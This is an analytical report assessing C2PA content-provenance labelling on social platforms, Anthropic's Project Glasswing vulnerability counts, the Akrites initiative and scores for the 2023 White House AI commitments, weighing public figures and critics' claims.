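| Steering committee | Among others, Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and, since July 2026, TikTok |

Most of this took substantial work. Google had to build signing into a phone, and OpenAI had to add it to the process that produces every Sora video. By Spence's reasoning, a company that cared only about publicity would have been less likely to do this work. An outsider who saw only this table would probably conclude that the members were doing what they had endorsed.

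The membership total is much weaker evidence. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports a community of more than 6,000 members. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) wrote that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials". Both can be true only if practically every member runs a working application, and neither group offers evidence of that. C2PA seems to have counted members who endorse the standard as members who have implemented it.

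### 516 posts on five platforms

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large test of whether users see labels on AI-made content. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. If Indicator divided the posts evenly among the platforms, the other four averaged about 27%.

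Google and Meta regularly failed to label content on their platforms even when it came from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, then published an analysis of which platforms had recognised which company's files.

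| Platform | October 2025 | March 2026 | Recognised in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Below 55% | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's files, but not Google's |
| YouTube | Below 55% | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI; missed Meta's |
| TikTok | Below 55% | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | Below 55% | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

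LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but LinkedIn recognised OpenAI and Google, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Google both write C2PA manifests, but they use different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI uses. Meta AI writes an older, unsigned kind of tag maintained by IPTC, which Pinterest read and LinkedIn ignored.

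Instagram apparently checked for Meta's tag and not for C2PA manifests. If a third of the 105 images it was tested on came from Meta AI, it still missed more than half of those, which should have been the easiest for it to detect.

IPTC recommends that every AI tool write both kinds of record. Going by the March results, that could bring LinkedIn and Pinterest close to 100% without either platform changing its software.

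The improvement since October is real but hard to measure, because the mix of tools changed. A simple average of the scores rose from 33% in October to about 46% in March. The October posts included some from TikTok's in-app tool, which TikTok always labelled, while the March posts came only from the other three companies' tools. By March TikTok was labelling files from other companies' tools, so it probably improved more than its score indicates. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% might partly reflect a set of files that suited its software.

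Both audits also used only AI-made content, so a platform that labeled every post would have scored 100%. A better test would mix in ordinary photographs and count false labels too. The audits were lenient in another way, because Indicator did not try to evade detection. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the manifest first or use a tool that never adds one.

### One video on eight platforms

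The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test that covered more of the process. In October 2025, the newspaper made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file carried a credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", and then posted it to eight platforms using their default settings.

Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. It labelled the clip "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the credential, so viewers could not inspect the video's origin.

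One clip can't give a reliable rate for any platform, and the companies had not all made the same promise. TikTok and LinkedIn fell short most clearly, because they had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. X had belonged to C2PA as Twitter but left after Elon Musk bought it.

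LinkedIn quickly closed part of that gap. According to IPTC, by March 2026 LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube were labelling every OpenAI image and video in Indicator's test.

### Where the label gets lost

For a viewer to see a label and check its source, five things have to go right, often at different companies.

| Link | What has to happen | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The AI tool or camera writes a correct, signed record | Sora's version for software developers added no credential; Meta AI wrote only an unsigned tag |
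| Upload | The record reaches the platform intact | In March, labelling depended partly on the device that Indicator used to upload |
| Preservation | The platform keeps the record when it compresses and stores the file | All eight platforms removed it |
| Reading | The platform's software understands the record | Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's |
| Display | The viewer sees a clear notice | YouTube put its notice in a description that viewers had to open |

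A platform can read a credential, show a label and then discard the credential, as YouTube may have done. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use the data only internally. A company could therefore claim to "support" Content Credentials while its users see no difference.

Google has products at almost every stage between creating content and displaying it. Its Pixel 10 has the top security rating and its image generator writes manifests, yet YouTube labelled only about half of the test posts in March. The teams that build phones, AI models and video sites presumably have different managers and priorities. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling explains this gap better than the idea that Google as a whole is pretending.

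Meta's record is harder to defend. When it joined the steering committee in September 2024, C2PA (2024) announced that "Meta's commitment to Content Credentials increases transparency" for users of its apps. Eighteen months later, Indicator found that Meta's generator did not seem to add Content Credentials and that Instagram did not seem to check for them. Meta was still marking its images in another way, but it was helping to govern a standard that two of its main products apparently weren't using.

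Platforms may fail to preserve manifests partly because of the expense. They re-encode the files people upload, and they would have to change that process to keep the manifests. In a blog post, the software engineer Sean Goedecke estimates that C2PA adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which he calls "big money" for a social network. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion images would need 100 terabytes of storage. A company of Meta's size could afford that, though sending the extra data to every viewer would cost more. A platform could avoid most of that traffic by storing the manifest separately and sending it only on request.

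Evidence from earlier in the chain can't reveal these failures. The study of White House commitments gave signatories high scores for provenance based on public disclosures, which don't show whether a label reaches the screen.

### What the specification claims, and what critics say it lacks

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues argued that the credential itself is not sound, contrary to what the platform tests assume. They examined the specification, several validators and the conformance programme. They also modelled the core protocols mathematically to search for attacks, and describe this as the first such analysis of C2PA.

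They counted only two security claims in C2PA, added three goals that they think any such system needs, and concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

| Security goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Weakness the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credential | Yes | Validators don't have to check for revoked certificates, so a forger can use a compromised key |
| Validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The same |
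| The signer and the validator agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature |
| Validators with the same rules and trust lists reach the same verdict | No | Certified validators contradicted each other |
| Validators detect a change anywhere in the file | No | Some parts of the file are outside the signature's protection |

In an example of the last weakness, Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature did not cover. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location, a certified validator displayed the false one without a warning. C2PA permits these unprotected areas so that people can remove private details after taking a photo. The researchers would prefer an additional signature for each removal.

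A flaw in a Nikon camera shows why revocation matters. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the Z6 III could combine several images, one of them from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result as authentic. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Adam Horshack then used a Z6 III to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, another certified validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

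C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Its rules allow a validator to ask the certificate's issuer online, which can reveal who is checking what, but forbid it from downloading a list of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the list would protect privacy better. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared their work with a human rights study of the standard and found overlapping problems. For instance, web-based validators receive the whole media file along with the user's internet address, which could endanger a journalist in a war zone. Requiring every validator to check online would increase that risk.

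Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

The researchers had been less critical two months earlier. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a notice for a talk by two of them, says C2PA achieves its "limited goal" of making tampering evident. The two verdicts seem to differ because they assume different attackers. Nobody can alter the signed statements unnoticed while the signing key is safe, but once an attacker has the key, revoking its certificate helps only if validators check for revocation. The harsher verdict is fair for a court or a newsroom, where somebody may have a strong motive to forge a photograph. It matters less for labels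 on AI content, since a person hiding the use of AI can delete the credential.

Neal Krawetz, a co-author of the critique, has criticised C2PA since 2021 and runs his own photo-analysis service, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the researchers published examples of altered files, and anyone can check such claims by running a validator. Endorsements from security agencies are weaker evidence. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies issued guidance in January 2025 that described Content Credentials as a provenance solution, but one of the critique's co-authors works for the NSA.

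C2PA does not appear to have published a reply, but the researchers say that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. They also say that version 2.4, which came out the same month as their critique, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Microsoft's more favourable view

Microsoft Research's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (Young et al., 2026) covered some of the same ground from inside the coalition in February, two months before the critique. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Andrew Jenks, who co-wrote the report, was C2PA's executive chair when The Washington Post ran its test.

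The report is frank for one by a founder. It warns of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look fake or fake content look real. For example, an attacker might make a trivial change to a genuine news photo with an AI editor so that platforms label the whole picture as AI-modified. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of an image was edited. They also conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. Manufacturers would need to keep the signing process in a secure part of the hardware.

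Their main remedy is to combine the manifest with an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the image that software can detect even after some editing. The watermark would contain an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so the manifest could be recovered even if a platform removed the credential. Platforms would still have to look for the watermark and tell their users what they found.

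The two groups disagree most about certification. Young and colleagues write that since version 2.3, the conformance programme "defines and enforces security levels" for signing certificates, and they recommend that companies rely on its public register. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme sets no security requirements for validators and depends mainly on what companies report about themselves. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Microsoft is discussing the devices and software that sign files, while the critics are discussing the software that checks them. The critics' full study also examined version 0.1 of the programme, which C2PA may since have improved.

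The Content Authenticity Initiative says the programme "validates that an implementation correctly creates, signs, and reads C2PA manifests". This claim is too strong if companies certify themselves without anybody running their software. C2PA could settle the question by publishing the test results for each certified product.

Microsoft advises using the standard now and improving it, with validated manifests as the default source for labels on social media. Golaszewski and colleagues call the standard promising, but they would keep it out of journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence until C2PA fixes it.

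### "Adoption will take time"

Defenders of the standard reasonably attribute the missing labels to gradual adoption. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, told The Washington Post that "adoption will take time and this work is ongoing". When TikTok joined, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* likewise described broad availability as an iterative process. Parsons told Indicator in October 2025 that he expected more platforms to display labels in the coming months, and by March four of the five labeled more content.

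The standard is also still reaching new products. Phones and cameras take years to design, and owners may keep them for many more. Apple may soon offer something similar, since 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* reports that a test version of iOS 27 contains references to a feature for authenticating iPhone photos.

Safetensors spread faster than Content Credentials, but Hugging Face controlled both the format and the main website for sharing models. C2PA has no such power over its members. LinkedIn can label a picture from Google only if the two competitors support the same version of a long specification.

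This defence is weakest where a company can act alone. Google could have labelled its own generator's videos on YouTube, and Meta could have done the same on Instagram. Both failed to do so consistently almost four years after version 1.0 of the specification was published. Meta's Nick Clegg said in February 2024 that it was important to help people know when photorealistic content came from AI, and two years later Instagram labelled one test image in seven.

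The companies' own figures aren't enough to establish how widely the standard is used. When TikTok joined the steering committee, C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, so it doesn't show how much the standard contributed. It also doesn't show what share of AI-made posts were labelled, because nobody outside TikTok knows how many were missed.

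### Laws that took effect in August 2026

Companies may also be adding labels because governments now require them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies that make or use AI in the European Union would face binding labelling duties from 2 August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. Rijo (2026) reported in *AI disclosure label* that by November, labels were compulsory for some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York.

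Both the EU and California now expect companies that make AI generators to offer a public tool for detecting their own output. California's requirement applied immediately to any provider with at least a million users. In the EU, 82 signatories of a code of practice had agreed to build such a tool, and all providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way.

Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS tested compliance with the California law in August at 13 companies large enough to be covered, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven did not seem to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that correctly identified all the test images from its own generator. This is a poor result, because a company can decide how to mark its own images, which should make them easier to recognise. The legal duty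 had not produced working tools at most of these companies by the deadline.

The laws can't explain everything C2PA has done. The founders published version 1.0 more than four years before August 2026, and Sony announced its camcorder in 2025. The new duties apply to AI-made content and don't require cameras to sign real footage. The Content Authenticity Initiative goes further, saying its growth "didn't happen because of hype, regulation, or any single technology shift". That may be true of the early members, but the claim is about the size of the group, which can grow without more content being labelled.

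The cause of the improvement between October and March is less clear. It came before the laws took effect, but companies already knew the date, and Indicator's October report had mentioned the coming rules. A platform that expected to need labels in August had good reason to start work over the winter.

Later events fit the legal explanation better. TikTok joined the steering committee six days before the deadline, and C2PA published a new implementation guide two days before it. Indicator also found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws had taken effect. X, which left the coalition years ago, began testing automatic AI labels in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Whatever X's motive, a platform can evidently move towards labelling without belonging to C2PA.

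The initiative and the laws may have depended on each other. A government can order companies to label AI content, but a platform can't reliably label files from other companies unless they agree on how to mark them. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports expert warnings that a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. C2PA had a specification and free software ready, which probably made compliance cheaper. If so, the standard is most of what C2PA added, and much of the recent labelling would have happened without it in some form.

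An outsider could tell the two explanations apart by posting the same files from countries with and without labelling laws. If YouTube labelled a video for viewers in Germany but not for viewers in a country with no such law, the law would be the more likely cause. Where the law requires only a visible label, an outsider could also check whether the platform preserves manifests. A platform that kept the full record and let users inspect it would be doing more than the law required.

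## Project Glasswing: counting the vulnerabilities found and fixed

Indicator had to make its own test posts to measure how often platforms label AI content. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with AI, outsiders can start from figures the company publishes. Critics have also drawn most of their evidence against the project from those figures.

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company would not release to the public because attackers could use it too. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company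 offered access to about 150 more, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. The credits are harder to value because "up to" sets no minimum, the computing presumably costs Anthropic less than the list price, and neither its May nor its June update gives the amount partners had used. Free access may also win customers, because participants pay for the model once the credits end.

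The donations are cash, but an outsider should check whether they were new. Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and $2.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security. Separately, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a joint grant of $12.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega from itself, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, an average of $2.5 million each. That average, the recipients and the route through the Linux Foundation all match Anthropic's $2.5 million donation, so the two announcements may describe the same money, although Anthropic could have given twice.

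Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. Its first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May, the 45th day, and included counts of flaws found and patched. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), written by a critic in June, still treated the promised report as due on 6 July. The promise was worded loosely enough that the May update could be read as fulfilling it or as preceding a report still due.

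Partners made a weaker promise to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", which lets each partner decide how much it can share.

### From a suspected bug to an installed patch

One flaw Anthropic describes was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let a criminal forge a security certificate and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Finding such a flaw protects people only after someone confirms it and tells the maintainers, the maintainers release a patch, and users install it.

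Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with totals for most of these steps, and a ledger listing each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The figures below are from 2 November 2026.

| Step | What happens | Anthropic's total | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A Claude model suspects a flaw | 37,966 | The total; 30,617 of these candidates have no ledger entry |
| Checking | An outside security firm tries to reproduce it | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed | The totals |
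| Private report | Anthropic or the firm tells the maintainers | 5,087 | An entry with its status and severity but no project name |
| Reply | The maintainers respond | 3,635 | The total |
| Patch | The maintainers release a fix | 629 | The project and the type of flaw, once a waiting period ends |
| Installation | Users update their software | None | Nothing |

The number of candidates is the largest figure but the weakest evidence, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checks it. The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that had already been reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review and warns that some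 may be false alarms.

The ledger is more carefully designed. Anthropic can't publish an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so it first publishes a hash of the details, the same kind of code that model signing uses to detect changes. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If Anthropic had softened Claude's original severity rating after a maintainer disagreed, the hashes would not match. But the date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records, so an outsider who wants independent proof of timing has to save copies of the ledger.

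### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted the ledger's entries in November. He found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the other entries, 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

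Maintainers had therefore fixed 217 of 5,083 reported flaws, or about 4%. Other choices of numerator and denominator give very different answers.

| Fixed flaws | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,083 reported flaws in Garrity's count | 4.3% |
| 629 patched according to the dashboard | 5,087 reported flaws on the dashboard | 12.4% |

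The 4,866 reported flaws are 92% of the 5,276 valid entries and 13% of all candidates. Poireault's article mistakenly describes them as almost 13% of the valid entries.

The 0.6% figure is the least fair to Anthropic, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Choosing between 4% and 12% is harder. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard, treats the 217 as part of the 629. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the report, but has no entry for the ledger's "fixed" status. Anthropic normally withholds details for about 45 days after a patch so that users can update, and one possible explanation is that the ledger doesn't mark a flaw as fixed until then.

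Garrity's other data also suggest that 217 is too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Garrity found them by searching advisories and Linux kernel changes as well as the ledger.

### How the fixed share fell while fixes rose

Garrity made the same count in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 others that Anthropic had reported, so about 9% were fixed. By November that share had halved, even though the number of fixes had risen, because Anthropic had more than doubled the number of reports. At least 55% of the reports in the November count were new since September, and most of those were probably still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows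 before a finder publishes the details. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws after September, the fixed share would have been about twice as high.

VulnCheck emphasised that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in those two months. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. A reader who saw only the ledger figure would conclude that patching had nearly stopped.

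Anthropic also can't release a patch for somebody else's project. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Companies can move faster on their own code. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. AI can also help write patches, but engineers still have to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. The models seldom removed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved, though newer models may do better.

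Even a perfect programme would not have a fixed share of 100%, because some reports don't warrant a patch. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 did not describe a vulnerability and six described low-severity flaws. The remaining nine were still awaiting a verdict, according to VulnCheck. Curl is one heavily examined project and can't represent the other 679.

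The share of flaws fixed gives every flaw the same weight, although one flaw in wolfSSL that allows forged certificates could do more damage than dozens of minor crashes. Among the flaws that had severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

### What is left of the criticism

Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine when Poireault's article came out, but in May it had given three reasons for the shortage of patches: many reports were still recent, its count probably missed patches released without a public advisory, and it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason was stronger in May, when the programme was six weeks old, than in November, when the earliest reports had been waiting for well over 90 days.

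Anthropic is also a bottleneck. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic lists only 1,862 reports sent to maintainers after such a check. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many more were real and unreported because it lacked the capacity to handle them. In June it had said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Between September and November, it added 11,813 candidates while the number of patches rose by 208, which makes the shift hard to see in the figures.

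In October, Anthropic announced its response, a scanner that open-source projects can opt into (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that these projects receive reports that no human has reviewed. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Garrity objects that Glasswing had promised to help maintainers. However, the scanner is voluntary, and Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

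Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug, and counts flaws that others already knew about as "withdrawn". VulnCheck describes a different problem when it links the duplicates to delay, arguing that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the flaw first. Anthropic admits that it had reported many of its duplicates, so maintainers probably received the same bug more than once. After removing the duplicates, it published lower totals in November than in October and explained why.

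Delay affects how many patches can be credited to Glasswing. In September, Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so those patches would have existed without Glasswing. Anthropic's definition of "patched upstream" should exclude them, but even a patch made after Anthropic's report may be partly due to another researcher who reported the same flaw.

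VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the programme's purpose. The figure is therefore weak evidence either way.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The project did bring publicity, but some of the repairs were real too. By November, the dashboard listed patched flaws in OpenSSL, LibreOffice, Wireshark and many other projects, and anyone can look up the advisories.

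### Akrites: shared repairs without a ledger

Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined, tries to solve the problem Glasswing exposed. Endor Labs, a founding member, justified the effort by observing that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the validated open-source flaws found in recent months.

The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a shared team that receives reports, coordinates repairs with maintainers and follows a single disclosure process, with the aim of replacing many overlapping reports with one reliable contact. Akrites would also act as "maintainer of last resort". One developer wrote on a security mailing list that they had heard this meant overriding maintainers who were too slow. Wheeler (2026) replied by citing the announcement, under which fixes go back to the original project on its maintainers' terms and the last-resort role applies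 only to packages with no active maintainer.

Alpha-Omega supplies the seed money, and members contribute engineers or funds. The announcement gives no amounts. Ericsson and Vodafone each mention money and expertise in their launch quotations. In its quotation, NVIDIA praises open-source AI as "the engine of American innovation" and offers nothing specific to Akrites.

*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that the team would start accepting reports the following month. The launch announcement promised no public ledger or regular count of fixes. Confidentiality is central to the design, and reasonably so, because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But Anthropic's ledger shows that an initiative can keep the details of flaws confidential and still publish how many it has reported and how many have patches.

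### What shared infrastructure needs to publish

Outsiders need four kinds of figures to judge a service like Akrites. The same figures would suit the incident exchange that NVIDIA's alliance has proposed, although its members would be reporting their own failures and might agree to publish only combined totals.

| Measure | Useful figure | Glasswing's open-source work | Akrites' launch announcement |
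|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Distinct reports, with duplicates removed | Yes | None |
| Response times | Share of each month's reports with a reply and a patch after 30 and 90 days | Only totals, plus dates for flaws it has revealed | None |
| Participation | Engineers, money and completed repairs from each member | Only Anthropic's own commitments | Names of members, without amounts |
| Results | Patches released, maintainers' severity ratings and share of users who have updated | Patches and some ratings, but no installations | None |

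Grouping reports by month avoids the problem with the 4% figure, because flaws reported in May would no longer share a denominator with flaws reported in October. It is also better than an average repair time, which can include only flaws that already have a patch. When Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 it had reported, so the average did not cover the other 455.

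Measures of participation should count the work a member contributes, not the flaws found in its products. Otherwise, a company that searched its own code thoroughly would seem worse than one that didn't search.

Patch installation is the most useful result and the hardest to measure. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, said at the Akrites launch that his company wanted to "measure success in patch deployment, not patch publication". The founders include banks and telephone companies, which know how quickly they update their own systems. They could publish that figure for a few important patches each year without revealing anything about a flaw that is still open.

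### The cost of keeping a public ledger

Garrity could write his critique because Anthropic had published a ledger with entries he could count. But Anthropic reported only a combined total for Glasswing's partners, who by May had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular partner has fixed all of its flaws or none, unless it publishes its results as Mozilla did.

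Other initiatives can choose more flattering numbers. Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). That rate of about 10% isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 4%, because Anthropic counts patches that maintainers have accepted and released, while Athena's total may include patches that they haven't.

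If critics use only the figures they can get, companies will learn to publish fewer of them. Critics can reduce that incentive by asking every initiative the same questions and recording any missing answers, instead of leaving the initiative out of the comparison. Donors have more power than critics. Alpha-Omega, for example, could make its support for Akrites conditional on a monthly count of reports, replies and patches.

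## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring sixteen companies on public evidence

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for the 16 companies that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. They applied the same 30 yes-or-no questions to each company and recorded missing answers. They also released their reasons for the scores, so outsiders can recompute the results and see what earned each point.

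### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The table shows the average score of all 16 companies on each of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | What it asks companies to do | Questions | Average score |
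|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks, and join a forum for shared standards | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Store unreleased weights securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats | 3 | 17% or 23%, depending on how one company counts |
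| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems | 2 | 34% |
| Provenance | Mark AI-made audio and images, and offer a tool that recognises them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children, and empower trust and safety teams | 4 | 55% |
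| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI research on problems such as cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, such as GPT-4, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A July signatory that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that the commitments applied to none of the models it sold.

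Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology official, found "a few sound practices" in the July text but called it "vague and voluntary", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also reported that Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, had said the agency could hold companies accountable for deceptive claims about AI. A company that falsely told customers it had kept a voluntary commitment might therefore face a legal risk.

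### How the scorers worked

Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside tests. They argued that this was fairer because each company controlled its own score. They read the main documents about each company's leading model, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed.

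Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is generous. Two people who each answered yes at random half the time would agree on about 240 decisions, so the scorers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed mainly because the wording of the commitments was ambiguous.

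A company's score could depend on how strictly the scorers read a promise. A partnership with a child-safety organisation was enough for "protecting children", but no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI. OpenAI still didn't earn the point, because the fund covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact.

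Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little. OpenAI finished one question ahead of Anthropic, and another pair of scorers might have reversed their order.

### The scores at the end of 2024

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

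In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give the average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The released scores total 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%. That average gives public reporting seven times the weight of any single question and more than twice the weight of model-weight security. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49%.

These figures are almost two years old, and at least two of the zeros look out of date. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By the same standard,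 Google and Microsoft would probably earn the point today, which would raise Google to 80% and Microsoft to 77% if nothing else had changed. Other scores may have fallen, since companies can abandon a practice or withdraw a document.

### Did joining the Frontier Model Forum help?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association that works on the safety of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group, 69.0% to 44.6%.

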